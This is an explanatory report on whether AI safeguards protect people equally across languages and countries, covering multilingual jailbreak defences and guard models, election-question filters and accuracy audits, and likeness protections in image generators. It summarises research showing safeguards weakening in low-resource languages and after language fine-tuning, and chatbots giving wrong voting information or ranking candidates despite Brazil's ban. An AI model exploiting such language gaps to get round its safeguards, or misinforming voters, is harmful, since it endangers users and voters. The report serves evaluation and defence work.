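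Either kind of training may need to be repeated when someone adapts the model. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which teaching a safety-trained model a new language weakened its safeguards, even though the new data was harmless. A group that improves a model's Hausa could therefore unintentionally make it less safe.

### Do simple English defences work elsewhere?

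A defence that needs fewer resources is to instruct the model to check its own answers for harm. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* tested this on six models in ten languages. The table shows unsafe response rates on plain HarmBench requests without and with the instruction.

| Model | English | Chinese | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% → 0% | 6% → 0% | 8% → 0% | 6% → 1% | 4% → 0% |
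| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% → 7% | 13% → 11% | 38% → 30% | 33% → 17% | 50% → 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% → 12% | 15% → 20% | 54% → 60% | 45% → 30% | 50% → 34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% → 28% | 12% → 17% | 45% → 36% | 17% → 3% | 48% → 36% |

The instruction worked in every language for GPT-4o, which needed it least. It made the two smallest models' English answers less safe, perhaps because these models follow complicated instructions poorly. Qwen's sharp improvement in Swahili may be misleading, since the researchers did not count garbled answers as unsafe. Across all the models, the instruction generally did not change which languages had the least safe answers.

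The researchers also trained a small classifier to block harmful answers. It worked well on new answers from the model that had supplied its training examples, but less well on answers from the other five models. On those five, the best version caught 89% of the harmful answers, but 45% of the answers it blocked were acceptable. All the answers were responses to harmful requests, so many of the acceptable ones were presumably refusals, and blocking a refusal does little harm. The same error rate in ordinary conversation would make a chatbot frustrating to use.

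### Translating text before checking it

A company with a good English filter can translate each message into English and check the translation. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, compared this approach with checking the original text for toxicity, using real posts and comments in 17 languages. The best translation system beat the best ready-made classifier in 13 of the 16 languages where the researchers could compare them, but it beat classifiers trained on the same language and kind of text in three of seven languages.

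Translation helped most in languages with plenty of text and good translation systems. A company that relied on it for every language could therefore protect all its users better and still widen the gap between languages. But when a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, did the checking, translating first helped in six of the seven lower-resource languages, probably because Llama was so poor at judging the originals.

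Safety-trained language models used as translators sometimes refused to translate toxic text, so the text never reached the filter. Extra training on translation stopped the refusals in every example that human annotators checked, but it improved the filter's accuracy mainly in languages with more text available.

Even when a translator doesn't refuse harmful text, the translation can lose what made it harmful. Many slurs have no English equivalent, and people often misspell abusive words on purpose or mix two languages in one sentence. An English filter would probably miss "Passdeutsche" if it were translated literally as "passport Germans".

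### Guard models for many languages

A multilingual guard model reads the original text, so it needs no translation. Recent open models are small enough to run cheaply on every message. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, covers 46 languages and has versions with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. *IndicGuard* (2026) covers ten major South Asian languages plus English, and its developers also tested it on six low-resource languages outside its training data.

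In some tests, guards have worked well in languages they weren't trained on. *CultureGuard* (2025) trained guards on between two and 12 languages and tested them on 20. The guards did about as well in new languages as in those they had trained on. Going from two training languages to four helped a lot, but adding more helped less and less. *CREST* (2025), a small guard designed to carry over to new languages, also did well in low-resource languages it hadn't been trained on.

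The results for African languages are much worse. *AfriGuard* tested guards on safe and unsafe prompts in ten of them, including Hausa, Amharic and Wolof. It used the F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms into one number, where 100% is perfect. Nearly half the guards scored about 53% or less. Tossing a coin would have scored about 50%, because the prompts were split roughly evenly between safe and unsafe.

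General-purpose chat models did better than the specialised guards. *CultureGuard* found the opposite, but it tested on data labelled under the same rules that its guard had learned. It acknowledges that a general model may define "unsafe" differently. Specialised guards seem to do best when both the rules and the languages match their training.

Local training data can make up for a guard model's small size. *AfriGuard* trained a guard model with 270 million parameters on African examples, and it performed competitively with Google's ShieldGemma 9B, which is over 30 times as large. The smaller model still did better in English than in the African languages.

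### Filters that silence harmless speech

The main objection to stronger filters is that they may block harmless speech in languages they handle poorly. For example, a filter might block a journalist's report in Hausa about kidnappings because it uses many of the same words a kidnapper would.

In the African languages tested, Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while the other guards tended to flag safe ones. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) measured how often guards changed their verdict when the language of a text changed. Among six smaller guards, the extra changes rose from 0.8 percentage points in French to 2.8 in Swahili and 3.2 in Amharic. Two of the six became more likely to block text in Swahili and Amharic, while a third missed more harm. False alarms in those two languages rose by only about one percentage point on average.

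When most messages are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most blocked messages are harmless too. *HaloGuard*'s smaller version wrongly flags 4.3% of safe prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones, averaged over seven test collections. If it checked 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, it would catch about 90 of the harmful ones and also block about 426 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so more than four in five blocked messages would be harmless. The real share may be lower, because everyday messages are easier to judge than test prompts. But if the false-alarm rate were twice as high in Hausa, Hausa speakers would have twice as many harmless messages blocked.

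Developers can reduce false alarms without accepting more harm. *HaloGuard*'s training data pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic and includes every language on both sides, so the guard should not learn to treat a language itself as a sign of harm. Its published error rates are not broken down by language, so they do not show how well this worked. *IndicGuard* wrongly refused none of the safe prompts in XSTest, but those prompts were written in English, so the result reveals little about false alarms in Tamil or Urdu.

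A company can also set the filter's cut-off separately for each language. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends this for classifiers that pass uncertain cases to people. It also advises companies to plan the number of human reviewers by language and, for a language with many uncertain cases, to collect more training data instead of lowering the standard. All of this requires software that identifies the language correctly, and such software is less reliable for low-resource languages.

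With any given filter, catching more harmful content means blocking more harmless speech, but a more accurate filter can reduce both errors. Among the open general-purpose models in the *AfriGuard* tests, those that classified prompts more accurately overall also raised fewer false alarms.

### Where native speakers are still needed

The template method automates almost everything, including the cultural cards, which its developers edited by hand only for a few languages they knew. Native or fluent speakers later rated a sample of prompts in 11 languages as natural and culturally fitting, but each language had only one or two raters. Errors in the other languages could go unnoticed.

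The method also starts from English requests, so it can add local names to the harms they cover but cannot add harms they leave out. For example, an English collection is unlikely to include a request to accuse a neighbour of witchcraft, although such an accusation can lead to a mob attack in some countries. Each local version also keeps the harm label of the English request, even though a local slur or a stricter law may make it more serious.

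Evidence from Singapore suggests that local examples are worth the expense. Lemofouet and colleagues describe LionGuard 2, a small filter built around Singaporean categories of harm and real Singlish. It outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 tests, and its developers found that adding simple translations to the training data made the filter worse.

The *AfriGuard* team consulted two experts on AI governance in Africa about which harms to include. A language model then wrote scenarios for each country, and software translated the resulting prompts. Three paid native speakers per language judged whether the scenarios were realistic and labelled around 2,000 prompts as safe or unsafe, and reviewers corrected the translations. The expense is modest for a large AI company, but each new language requires the same work again.

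## Do chatbots' election safeguards work equally well in every language and country?

A company can protect voters from wrong information by having its chatbot decline election questions and point users to an official source, or by trying to make its answers accurate. Declining should be much easier to extend to a new language, because answering correctly also requires current knowledge of a country's election rules, and sometimes a state's. But both safeguards have protected some voters far better than others.

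### Declining to answer in ten European languages

Microsoft and Google restricted their chatbots' election answers in 2024, after researchers found errors in 30% of Copilot's answers about elections and showed that chatbots would help plan disinformation campaigns. *Chatbots* (2024), a report by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, measured how consistently these restrictions worked. Stanusch and colleagues, several of whom work at AI Forensics, later published a fuller analysis.

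The researchers wrote 100 questions that a citizen might ask, half about the 2024 European Parliament election and half about the US presidential election. They translated the questions into nine other languages with Google Translate, had native speakers check the results, and put each version to Copilot twice, for 2,000 queries in all. Where possible, they used Dutch internet addresses so that the user's location would not cause differences between languages. They tested Gemini and ChatGPT on a much smaller scale, typing in 100 different queries across five languages by hand.

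Gemini declined 98% of the questions. ChatGPT had almost no election block, and some of its answers were wrong. It stated, for example, that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory, although Belgium does. Copilot blocked about half of the questions, but the share depended heavily on the language. These are AI Forensics' original figures:

| Language | EU election questions that Copilot blocked |
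|---|---|
| English | 90% |
| Polish | 80% |
| Italian | 74% |
| French | 72% |
| German | 28% |
| Dutch, Greek, Romanian, Swedish | under 30% each |

The later analysis gives slightly different numbers for the EU questions, from 93% in English to 23% in Greek. The rates for the US questions ranged from 96% in English to 20% in German.

A shortage of text might explain the result for Greek, but not for German, which is the EU's second most spoken language and has plenty of text available to developers. Copilot blocked nearly three times as many questions in Polish as in German, even though Polish has far fewer speakers.

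Another experiment suggests that the filter reacted to particular words. The researchers took ten questions in five languages and changed only the terms that referred to the election. The filter blocked questions with EU terms 71.8% of the time and questions with US terms 91% of the time. In Dutch, the rates were 39% and 74%. The matched questions in the main test had shown almost no overall difference between the two elections, so it is uncertain whether the filter generally blocked questions with US terms more often. But in both experiments, it blocked Dutch questions about the US election more often than those about the EU election, in which most Dutch speakers could vote.

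### A filter that improved within weeks

*Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, by the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch, describes a much larger test, conducted only in German. AlgorithmWatch wrote 817 prompts about three German state elections held in September 2024 and collected nearly 600,000 answers from Copilot, Gemini and two OpenAI models. In August, Copilot blocked about 35% of the questions. AlgorithmWatch reported this to Microsoft, and by the last of the three elections Copilot was blocking about 80%.

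The improvement was so fast that Microsoft probably already had the data and technical means to filter German, but had not tested the filter enough in German before releasing it. Even after the improvement, Copilot blocked about 80% of questions about voting procedures but sometimes only 2% of those about parties or candidates.

When Stanusch and colleagues retested Copilot on EU election questions, however, they discovered by chance that its blocking rate had dropped sharply, leaving English, Polish, Dutch and Romanian all at about 30%. Protection did not improve for Dutch and Romanian speakers, who had been among the least protected.

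The retest counted only blocks, so it does not measure the quality of the answers that replaced them. Of the answers Copilot did give to AlgorithmWatch's German questions, 93% came with links, and AlgorithmWatch estimated that 5% to 10% contained clear factual errors. Blocking such answers therefore withholds a lot of correct information to prevent a few mistakes.

The case for blocking Gemini's election answers was stronger because, without the election filter, Gemini gave inaccurate answers 45% of the time before the first two state elections and 60% before the third. Google applied the filter on the Gemini website but not in the API, which other companies use to build Gemini into their own products. Voters using those products could therefore get wrong answers that the filter blocked on the website.

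### Did the blocks reach West Africa?

Two tests from late 2024 give some idea of how the same chatbots treated elections outside Europe and the United States. For *AI Continues to Disinform Users on Electoral Questions*, AfricTivistes, a pan-African network of digital activists, asked five chatbots 14 questions in French and Wolof before Senegal's legislative election. For *Bots on Ballots*, the Berlin organisation Democracy Reporting International and its Ghanaian partner, DAI-Africa, asked four chatbots 11 questions before Ghana's general election. The table compares how often Gemini and Copilot declined to answer.

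| Election | Language of the questions | Gemini declined | Copilot declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and US, 2024 | five languages (Gemini), ten (Copilot) | 98% | about 50% |
| German states, September 2024 | German | no figure | about 80% |
| Senegal, 2024 | French and Wolof | 93% | 7% |
| Ghana, 2024 | English and four Ghanaian languages | 73% | about 7% |

Gemini's block extended to both African countries, but in Ghana it let through about a quarter of the questions, and Gemini answered every one wrongly or only partly correctly.

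Copilot had blocked 72% of the French questions about the EU election that summer, but it declined only 7% of the questions in Senegal, half of which were in French. The gap could reflect a difference between countries or a change over time, since Copilot's blocking of EU questions had also fallen within three months. Neither African test included matched questions about a European election, so the results fit both explanations.

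AfricTivistes and Democracy Reporting International both consider Gemini's refusals more responsible than unreliable answers. The Ghanaian results support this view, since 73% of Copilot's responses there were wrong or only partly correct. The German estimate of 5% to 10% counted only clear errors, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is very large. Ghanaian voters probably needed Gemini's refusals more than German voters did, yet Gemini refused much less often in Ghana.

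### Wrong answers in Ghana and Senegal

The test in Ghana used English and the country's four most widely spoken local languages, Akan, Dagbani, Ewe and Ga, which together cover about 85% of the population. The questions were practical, such as how to register, when polling stations open and what to do if you cannot vote in person. Testers asked each chatbot every question once in each language, for a total of 220 responses.

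Overall, 24% of the responses were correct, 11% were partly correct, 46% were incorrect and 19% were refusals. The 57% described as "either misleading or incomplete" in the study's summary combines the incorrect and partly correct answers.

ChatGPT answered 73% of the questions correctly in English but only 18% in Akan and none in Ga. Claude had the best overall score, at 51%, and an odd pattern across languages:

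| | English | Akan | Dagbani | Ewe | Ga |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's correct answers | 55% | 82% | 82% | 36% | 0% |

Each language had only 11 questions, so the difference between 55% and 82% is six correct answers versus nine, which could be due to chance. The result for Ga is much firmer because none of the four chatbots answered any question correctly in that language. The chatbots sometimes got dates or the law wrong, and sometimes wrote such poor Ga or Ewe that their answers made little sense. They did better on simple facts than on procedures, such as the rules for a run-off.

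In Senegal, 41% of the answers in French and 47% of those in Wolof were partly or completely wrong. With 70 responses in each language, that is a difference of about four answers. The high error rate in French is more informative than this gap. An enormous amount of text exists in French, so the frequent errors suggest that the chatbots had too little information about Senegalese elections.

A rough comparison, however, suggests that ChatGPT's much worse results in Akan and Ga owe more to language than to country. ChatGPT got three of the 11 English questions about Ghana wrong or partly wrong, while AlgorithmWatch found inaccuracies in about 14% of GPT-4o's German answers about the state elections. With so few Ghanaian questions, the difference could easily be due to chance.

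### Sinhala, Tamil and English in Sri Lanka

The local language did not always come off worse. Democracy Reporting International's *Biased by Design* reports a test before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, in which ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and DeepSeek answered 18 questions in English, Sinhala and Tamil. These are the results for questions about the electoral process:

| Language | Correct | False or misleading |
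|---|---|---|
| Sinhala | 71.8% | 17.2% |
| English | 68.1% | 21.9% |
| Tamil | 64.1% | 21.9% |

The percentages imply 64 answers per language, so Sinhala led Tamil by about five answers. The test is reasonable evidence that the chatbots were usable in Sinhala, but not that they were better in Sinhala than in English.

The choice of chatbot mattered more. Gemini gave false or misleading answers 10.4% of the time, Copilot 16.7%, ChatGPT 18.8% and DeepSeek 35.4%. When the testers asked about current candidates, all four gave outdated or incorrect answers, often about earlier elections. Official Sri Lankan websites had not yet published current information, so a chatbot that searched the web would have found little to correct its answers.

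The study also looked for political bias in answers on sensitive topics such as workers' rights. It rated 50% of the English answers as partisan, 37.5% of the Tamil ones and 12.5% of the Sinhala ones. These percentages appear to be based on only eight answers per language, too few to show that chatbots treat Tamil speakers differently.

Gemini refused to answer election questions before Germany's federal election in February 2025, but it later answered them in Sri Lanka. Democracy Reporting International suggests that Google either had changed its policy or was applying its restrictions differently from country to country.

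### English and Spanish in the same American states

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) provides a much better controlled comparison of languages. Before the 2026 US midterms, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, tested six models, each from a different company, in English and Spanish. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions based on a false or misleading claim, and they collected 2,400 answers in total.

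The researchers compiled the correct answers to the ordinary questions from official sources. An AI model then looked for possible errors and omissions in the responses, and seven analysts made the final judgments. An answer counted as accurate only if it was also complete enough for a voter to act on safely. Because the election and the rules were the same in both languages, a drop in accuracy in Spanish is due to the language.

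| Model | Accurate and complete, English | Accurate and complete, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | more than 20 points lower |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |
| All six | 71% | 55% |

The overall decline in accuracy was 16 percentage points, or about 23% of the English rate. The study's list of key findings incorrectly gives it as "16 percent".

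Nearly two-thirds of the decline came from answers that were correct but left out something important. A response might omit a deadline, for example, or fail to mention that a voter without the required identification can cast a provisional ballot. Outdated or wrong answers were also more common in Spanish (18%) than in English (12%). When the question was whether a person can vote by mail in a given state, only 42% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, 35 percentage points fewer than in English. Some Spanish answers translated official terms literally and confused polling places with county election offices.

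The gap almost disappeared on the leading questions, where the models refuted the false claim in 91% of the English answers and 89% of the Spanish ones. These questions covered well-known controversies that journalists had already fact-checked at length. If a conclusion appears often in its training data, a model can repeat it in any language it handles well, but details of Ohio's address-change rules appear in few places, probably mostly in English.

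Differences in web searching may explain part of the gap. On the leading questions, about 3% of English answers and one in six Spanish answers cited no source. On the ordinary questions, answers without sources were complete only a third of the time across both languages, and less than a tenth of the time in Spanish. The researchers think the models probably hadn't searched the web when they cited no source. If so, a developer could narrow the gap without new training data by making a model search as often in Spanish as in English.

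The absolute accuracy rates warrant more caution than the gap. The ten states had complicated or recently changed rules, so the questions were harder than average. The researchers also reached five of the six models through APIs, which may lack election safeguards that the consumer chatbots have. They asked each question only once, so the results for individual states are less certain than the overall gap.

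### Plenty of text, but worse sources

A general lack of text cannot explain the American gap, because Spanish is one of the world's most widely written languages. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, an audit for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading chatbots on news topics in seven languages. They found even higher failure rates in Russian and Chinese.

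| Language | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Russian | 55% |
| Chinese | 51% |
| Spanish | 48% |
| German | 43% |
| English | 43% |
| Italian | 39% |
| French | 34% |

Sadeghi and colleagues attribute the high rates to the chatbots' reliance on low-quality sources and state-controlled narratives in some languages. This would explain why the ranking of languages does not follow the amount of text available in each. A chatbot that searches the web in Russian will find plenty of material about the war in Ukraine, but much of it repeats the Russian government's version of events.

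The failure rate is an imperfect measure of protection because it counts non-answers as well as false claims. A chatbot that declined every doubtful question in Chinese would score as badly as one that repeated propaganda. The test also covered news in general, so the figures do not show how often voters would get wrong information about an election.

### Does it matter where the user is?

Language and location usually go together, so it is hard to tell which one a chatbot is responding to. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues separated the two in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* by sending the same statements in 13 languages from 12 countries. They reached eight online models through VPNs, services that make a user appear to be somewhere else, and ran other models on their own computers. The statements covered politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and general dangers, and the models gave more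 than 700,000 answers.

The study counted both "hard moderation", meaning outright refusals, and "soft moderation", which includes evasive answers, heavy disclaimers and false information. By language, the combined rate ranged from 22% in Portuguese to 34% in Zulu, with German at 28%. Location made less difference on average. The rate was highest from Russia, at 33.0%, compared with an average of 29.8% across all locations.

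Russia's slightly higher moderation average may have little to do with how a model treats Russian users. OpenAI and Google did not offer their models in Russia, so the Russian results came only from DeepSeek, Grok and Claude. Claude moderated more than any other model in the study, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 moderated least. Leaving out the OpenAI models would raise the average even if every remaining model behaved the same everywhere.

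Location seemed to matter more in some cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics more than 50% of the time when the request came from India, about 35% when it came from Germany and about 29% when it came from Brazil. The model and the statements were the same, so availability cannot explain the difference.

The high rate of moderation in Zulu may again reflect poor comprehension rather than caution. Most of it was soft moderation, which includes irrelevant answers, and German had the highest rate of outright refusals. The Zulu rate therefore may not contradict the finding that models often fail to refuse harmful requests in that language.

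This evidence doesn't show whether a consumer chatbot's election filter depends on the user's location. Lipphardt and colleagues used APIs, and in 2024 Gemini's API lacked the election block used on its website. To test whether location affects the filters, researchers would need to repeat the Copilot audit from several countries, using the same languages and questions.

### Brazil's ban on ranking candidates

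In March 2026, Brazil's electoral court banned AI systems from ranking or recommending candidates, even when a user asks them to. *Boca de IA* (2026), by ITS Rio, a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, tested seven chatbots shortly before the rule and again about two months after it. Testers used new free accounts and asked in Portuguese whom to vote for, who would be the best president or state governor, and who would do most about crime, health or the economy.

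| Chatbot | Answers that ranked candidates, March | Answers that ranked candidates, May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

Ranking became more common overall after the ban, although DeepSeek, Grok and Perplexity did it less often. Each chatbot answered only about a dozen questions, so the small changes mean little, but the changes for Meta AI, Claude and DeepSeek are too large to dismiss.

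In March, Meta AI systematically blocked election questions. In April, Meta replaced the Llama model behind the chatbot with its new Muse model, and by May every answer in the test contained some kind of ranking. ITS Rio suggests that the upgrade may have caused the change. If so, a side effect of the upgrade was to remove a working safeguard for voters.

The numbers overstate how often chatbots told people whom to vote for. No court had yet interpreted the rule, so ITS Rio counted any ordering of candidates, whatever the criterion. Claude, for instance, said it could not name the best candidate but then listed the main contenders with their positions in the polls. Grok came closer to a recommendation when it advised a user worried about crime to consider Ronaldo Caiado, citing his record in reducing violence.

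According to Citizen Digital's *Chatbots at the ballot box*, reporters at the news agency AFP also found that ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini ranked candidates weeks after the ban. In August, OpenAI submitted a compliance plan to the court. In the plan, *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), OpenAI says ChatGPT combines training in political neutrality, rules against campaign use, automated detection and human review, rather than relying on a single election filter.

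Under this approach, the model determines which election questions to answer, and companies can give it better information. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced live vote counts from the Associated Press, initially only for the United States and Brazil. Voters in other countries would have to rely on whatever ChatGPT found from other sources.

### Are voters outside the West worse served?

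Without matched results from a Western country, the Brazilian results can't show whether chatbots' election safeguards work equally well across countries. ITS Rio found factual errors in only 4% of the answers, while Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study that found them in nearly 36% of answers about elections. The studies used different questions and different definitions of an error, so the lower Brazilian rate is weak evidence that Brazilians were better served.

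The tests in Ghana, Senegal and Sri Lanka have the same problem. They compared languages within one country, but none also tested the same chatbots at the same time with equivalent questions about a Western election. Even tests without such a control are scarce for the 2026 elections outside the Americas, and no test comparable to the Brazilian one seems to be available for Asia or Africa.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a matched design, although it was about news instead of elections. Over 14 days in February 2026, the researchers tested six chatbots on 2,100 factual questions drawn from same-day reports by six regional BBC services, including Hindi, Arabic, Turkish and one for the United States and Canada. The publisher, period and type of question were therefore similar for every region. The best chatbots chose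 the right answer from a list more than 90% of the time, but did noticeably worse when they had to write the answer themselves.

Wider comparisons do not show a simple divide between the West and everywhere else. In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) had experts grade eight free chatbots on political and social topics in 15 countries. Factual accuracy was highest in Brazil and Egypt, at 4.38 on a five-point scale, ahead of Canada and Japan at 4.25. It was lowest in Mexico, Colombia and Romania, between 3.75 and 3.81.

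The topics differed by country, which affects the ranking. Egypt's were elections and LGBTQ+ rights, which foreign journalists and human-rights groups have written about for decades. Romania's were healthcare and drug use. The chatbots described the structure of the Romanian health system well but left out the hospital fires and corruption cases that dominate Romanian news. A chatbot can therefore answer questions about a non-Western country well when the international press has covered the subject, but still miss what voters in an EU member state are arguing about.

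## Are less famous people less protected against faked images and voices?

Many likeness safeguards work only for people the AI company already knows about, so they protect famous people better. Less famous people used to have some protection because image generators were trained on too few pictures of them to depict them. That protection largely disappears when a user can upload someone's photograph or a recording of their voice.

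### How a system decides whom to protect

The simplest safeguard against faked likenesses is a filter that blocks any request containing a name on a list. In 2024, the image generator Midjourney returned no picture for any prompt containing "Trump", although many people share that name, according to Kayser-Bril's AlgorithmWatch article *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*.

Blocking one famous name stops relatively few harmless requests about other people with that name, but blocking every Nigerian councillor's name would stop harmless requests about everyone who shares a name with any of them. Someone would also have to update the list after each election. A company therefore has good reasons to keep its list short, and a short list will mostly contain famous people.

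Voice tools can use a similar list. The company stores recordings of the people it wants to protect and refuses to clone any voice that closely matches one of them.

Face matching can check both the photographs users upload and the pictures the AI generates. Software converts a face into a template, a list of numbers that stays similar across photographs of the same person. It compares the template with stored ones and reports a match when two are close enough. If the company has no template for someone, the software cannot recognise them.

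Storing far more faces would create a different problem. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. The chance that a photograph of an unlisted person matches at least one of N stored faces is then:

chance = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

With 1,000 stored faces, the chance of a false match is 0.1%. With 4 million, it is 98%, so the filter would block almost every holiday photograph. These figures use an invented error rate, but a longer list does protect more people and block more innocent pictures.

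Removing names from requests can protect a minor candidate as well as a president, because the system only has to detect a person's name, not match it to a list. When a user asked OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 for a picture of a named person, a language model first rewrote the request. Kayser-Bril gives the example of a German prompt about Hannah Neumann, a candidate for the European Parliament, giving a speech, which was rewritten to describe a blonde female politician without naming her. This method doesn't protect against the use of an uploaded photograph, which contains no name to remove.

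A company can also block everyone except people who have agreed to appear. OpenAI's video app Sora worked this way in 2025. Users who wanted to let others put them in videos recorded a "cameo" of themselves, and the app was supposed to refuse requests for anyone else. This default is the most favourable for unknown people because nobody has to recognise them or put them on a list. How well it works depends on how the company checks that the person agreed.

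### Eight American politicians on three platforms

The most detailed comparison of politicians is a Princeton University study, *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025). It tested whether three platforms would produce pictures of eight politicians. Four were on a presidential ticket: Donald Trump, J.D. Vance, Kamala Harris and Tim Walz. The others were Joe Biden, then president, and three politicians Harris was considering as running mates: Josh Shapiro, Mark Kelly and Andy Beshear.

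The researchers collected headlines from 31 news sites of high and low quality and chose 25 for each of the eight politicians. Some of the politicians had appeared in too few headlines, so the researchers took headlines about Trump or Harris and changed the name. They made all 25 of Walz's headlines and 22 of Beshear's this way. GPT-4o then turned each headline into a description of a photograph and wrote a second, slightly reworded version, which gave 400 prompts.

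From August to November 2024, the researchers sent all 400 prompts every week to OpenAI's DALL·E 3, Stability AI's Stable Image Core and StarryAI, a platform aimed at artists. Over 18 weeks, each platform received 7,200 requests.

| Platform | Blocked overall | Blocked, people on a ticket | Blocked, the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17% | 14.5% | 14% |
| Stability AI | 15% | 96% (from late October) | 31.5% (from late October) |
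| StarryAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stability AI blocked almost no prompts about any of the eight politicians until about two weeks before the election. It then suddenly began blocking around 64% of the prompts and continued until two weeks after the vote. After the change, it protected the candidates three times as often as the other politicians.

OpenAI showed almost no difference between the two groups. Each group had 200 prompts, so the overall rate should lie between 14% and 14.5%, but the paper gives 17% without explaining the discrepancy.

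OpenAI's blocking rate also matters less than it seems, because its rewriting removed nearly all the names. Every prompt named a politician, but only 1% still did after OpenAI had rewritten them, and most of those used "Vance" as a first name. A prompt that OpenAI let through would therefore usually produce a generic politician, which is the main reason OpenAI treated the two groups alike. Its blocking was also inconsistent. When OpenAI blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked the other version only 25% of the time, compared with 96% for Stability AI.

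### Candidacy mattered more than fame

Stability AI's gap is weak evidence that fame brings protection, because Biden was in the less protected group while he was president of the United States. Walz was in the more protected group, although the national press had written so little about him before August that the researchers had to adapt all his headlines. In the last week of October, Stability AI blocked prompts about Walz more often than prompts about Biden.

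A list of the four candidates' names would produce this pattern. It might also explain some of the blocks for the other politicians, because some of the prompts about them mentioned Harris. If Stability AI used such a list, protection depended on whether a person was running in that election. A candidate in Ghana, which voted a month later, would presumably have had no protection, however famous.

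The study also cannot show how the platforms would treat a local councillor, because even Beshear, the governor of Kentucky, is far better known than most elected politicians. Greene and colleagues recommend further tests on lesser-known figures and on leaders outside Western democracies.

### Famous people lost some of their protection in 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator and stopped blocking pictures of adult public figures, a policy change Willison highlighted in *Introducing 4o image generation*. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that OpenAI did not want to judge who was "important enough" to protect, so it created an opt-out list for anyone its models could depict.

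The list has the same rules for everyone, but it is more useful to people who know it exists and have staff to watch for fakes. A local politician would also have to find out whether the model could depict them, and that could change with the next model.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports a test of the new rules by the Tow Center, a journalism research institute at Columbia University. In autumn 2025, its researchers asked six generators to show fifteen politicians, technology executives and other well-known people at a protest. The article describes the results for five of the generators:

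| Generator | Response |
|---|---|
| Grok | allowed all fifteen people |
| Meta AI | declined only Taylor Swift |
| ChatGPT | allowed about half, including Vance, Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York |
| Gemini | allowed several people, including Trump, Biden and Swift |
| Sora | made no video of a person unless the user tagged that person's cameo |

Gemini had been one of the strictest generators until Google released a new image model that October. The gap in protection between famous and unknown people therefore probably narrowed during 2025, but mainly because companies protected famous people less. Copilot's election filter had become more even across languages in the same way.

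The test included no obscure people, so it did not directly measure whether they are less protected. One result suggests that obscurity mattered, though. Grok and Meta AI each generated a picture of Zohran Mamdani, the Democratic candidate for mayor of New York, but neither picture looked like him. Mamdani had been a little-known state legislator until that year, so the models had probably been trained on few pictures of him.

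### When obscurity is a protection

An image generator learns what a named person looks like from captioned pictures. Its training data may include many thousands of pictures of Trump but none of a particular councillor, in which case it will draw a stranger when a user asks for the councillor. On this argument, companies concentrate on protecting famous people because only famous people are at risk.

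AlgorithmWatch's experiment before the 2024 European Parliament election supports the argument. Kayser-Bril's team wrote four harmless prompts, such as one about a candidate giving a speech to a crowd, in English and German. They ran the prompts for every German candidate from the main democratic parties and collected 8,700 images from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E. The images could rarely have been mistaken for the real candidates.

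Safeguards alone do not explain this result, since the tools refused to produce an image only 40 times. For DALL·E, the rewriting of names would be enough to explain it. The other explanation is that the models did not know the candidates' faces, and the pictures that some names produced support this. Prompts about the politician Alexandra Geese sometimes led to pictures of geese, and the names "Rosa" and "Kindling" also produced pictures of the things they mean in English.

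The experiment is weaker evidence that fame made the difference. Kayser-Bril does not say how many images were realistic or whether the realistic ones showed the better-known candidates, so the link to obscurity is plausible but only inferred.

The candidates who saw the pictures were relieved. Geese felt lucky that the tools misread her name. Carola Rackete, a leading candidate for the Left party, objected that realism didn't matter and that a generator should not produce a picture of anyone without their consent.

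Unrealistic pictures can also do harm. Obscurity protected these candidates from accurate fakes, but the tools' pictures of them relied on stereotypes. Given only names, the tools put some women in headscarves and associated some people with anger and possible violence. Kayser-Bril saw this as possible evidence of anti-Muslim bias.

Even the protection against accurate fakes is fragile. A candidate who suddenly becomes famous can lose it when a company trains its next model on newer pictures. A generator that looks up photographs on the web would not need pictures of the person in its training data.

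### A photograph makes up for missing fame

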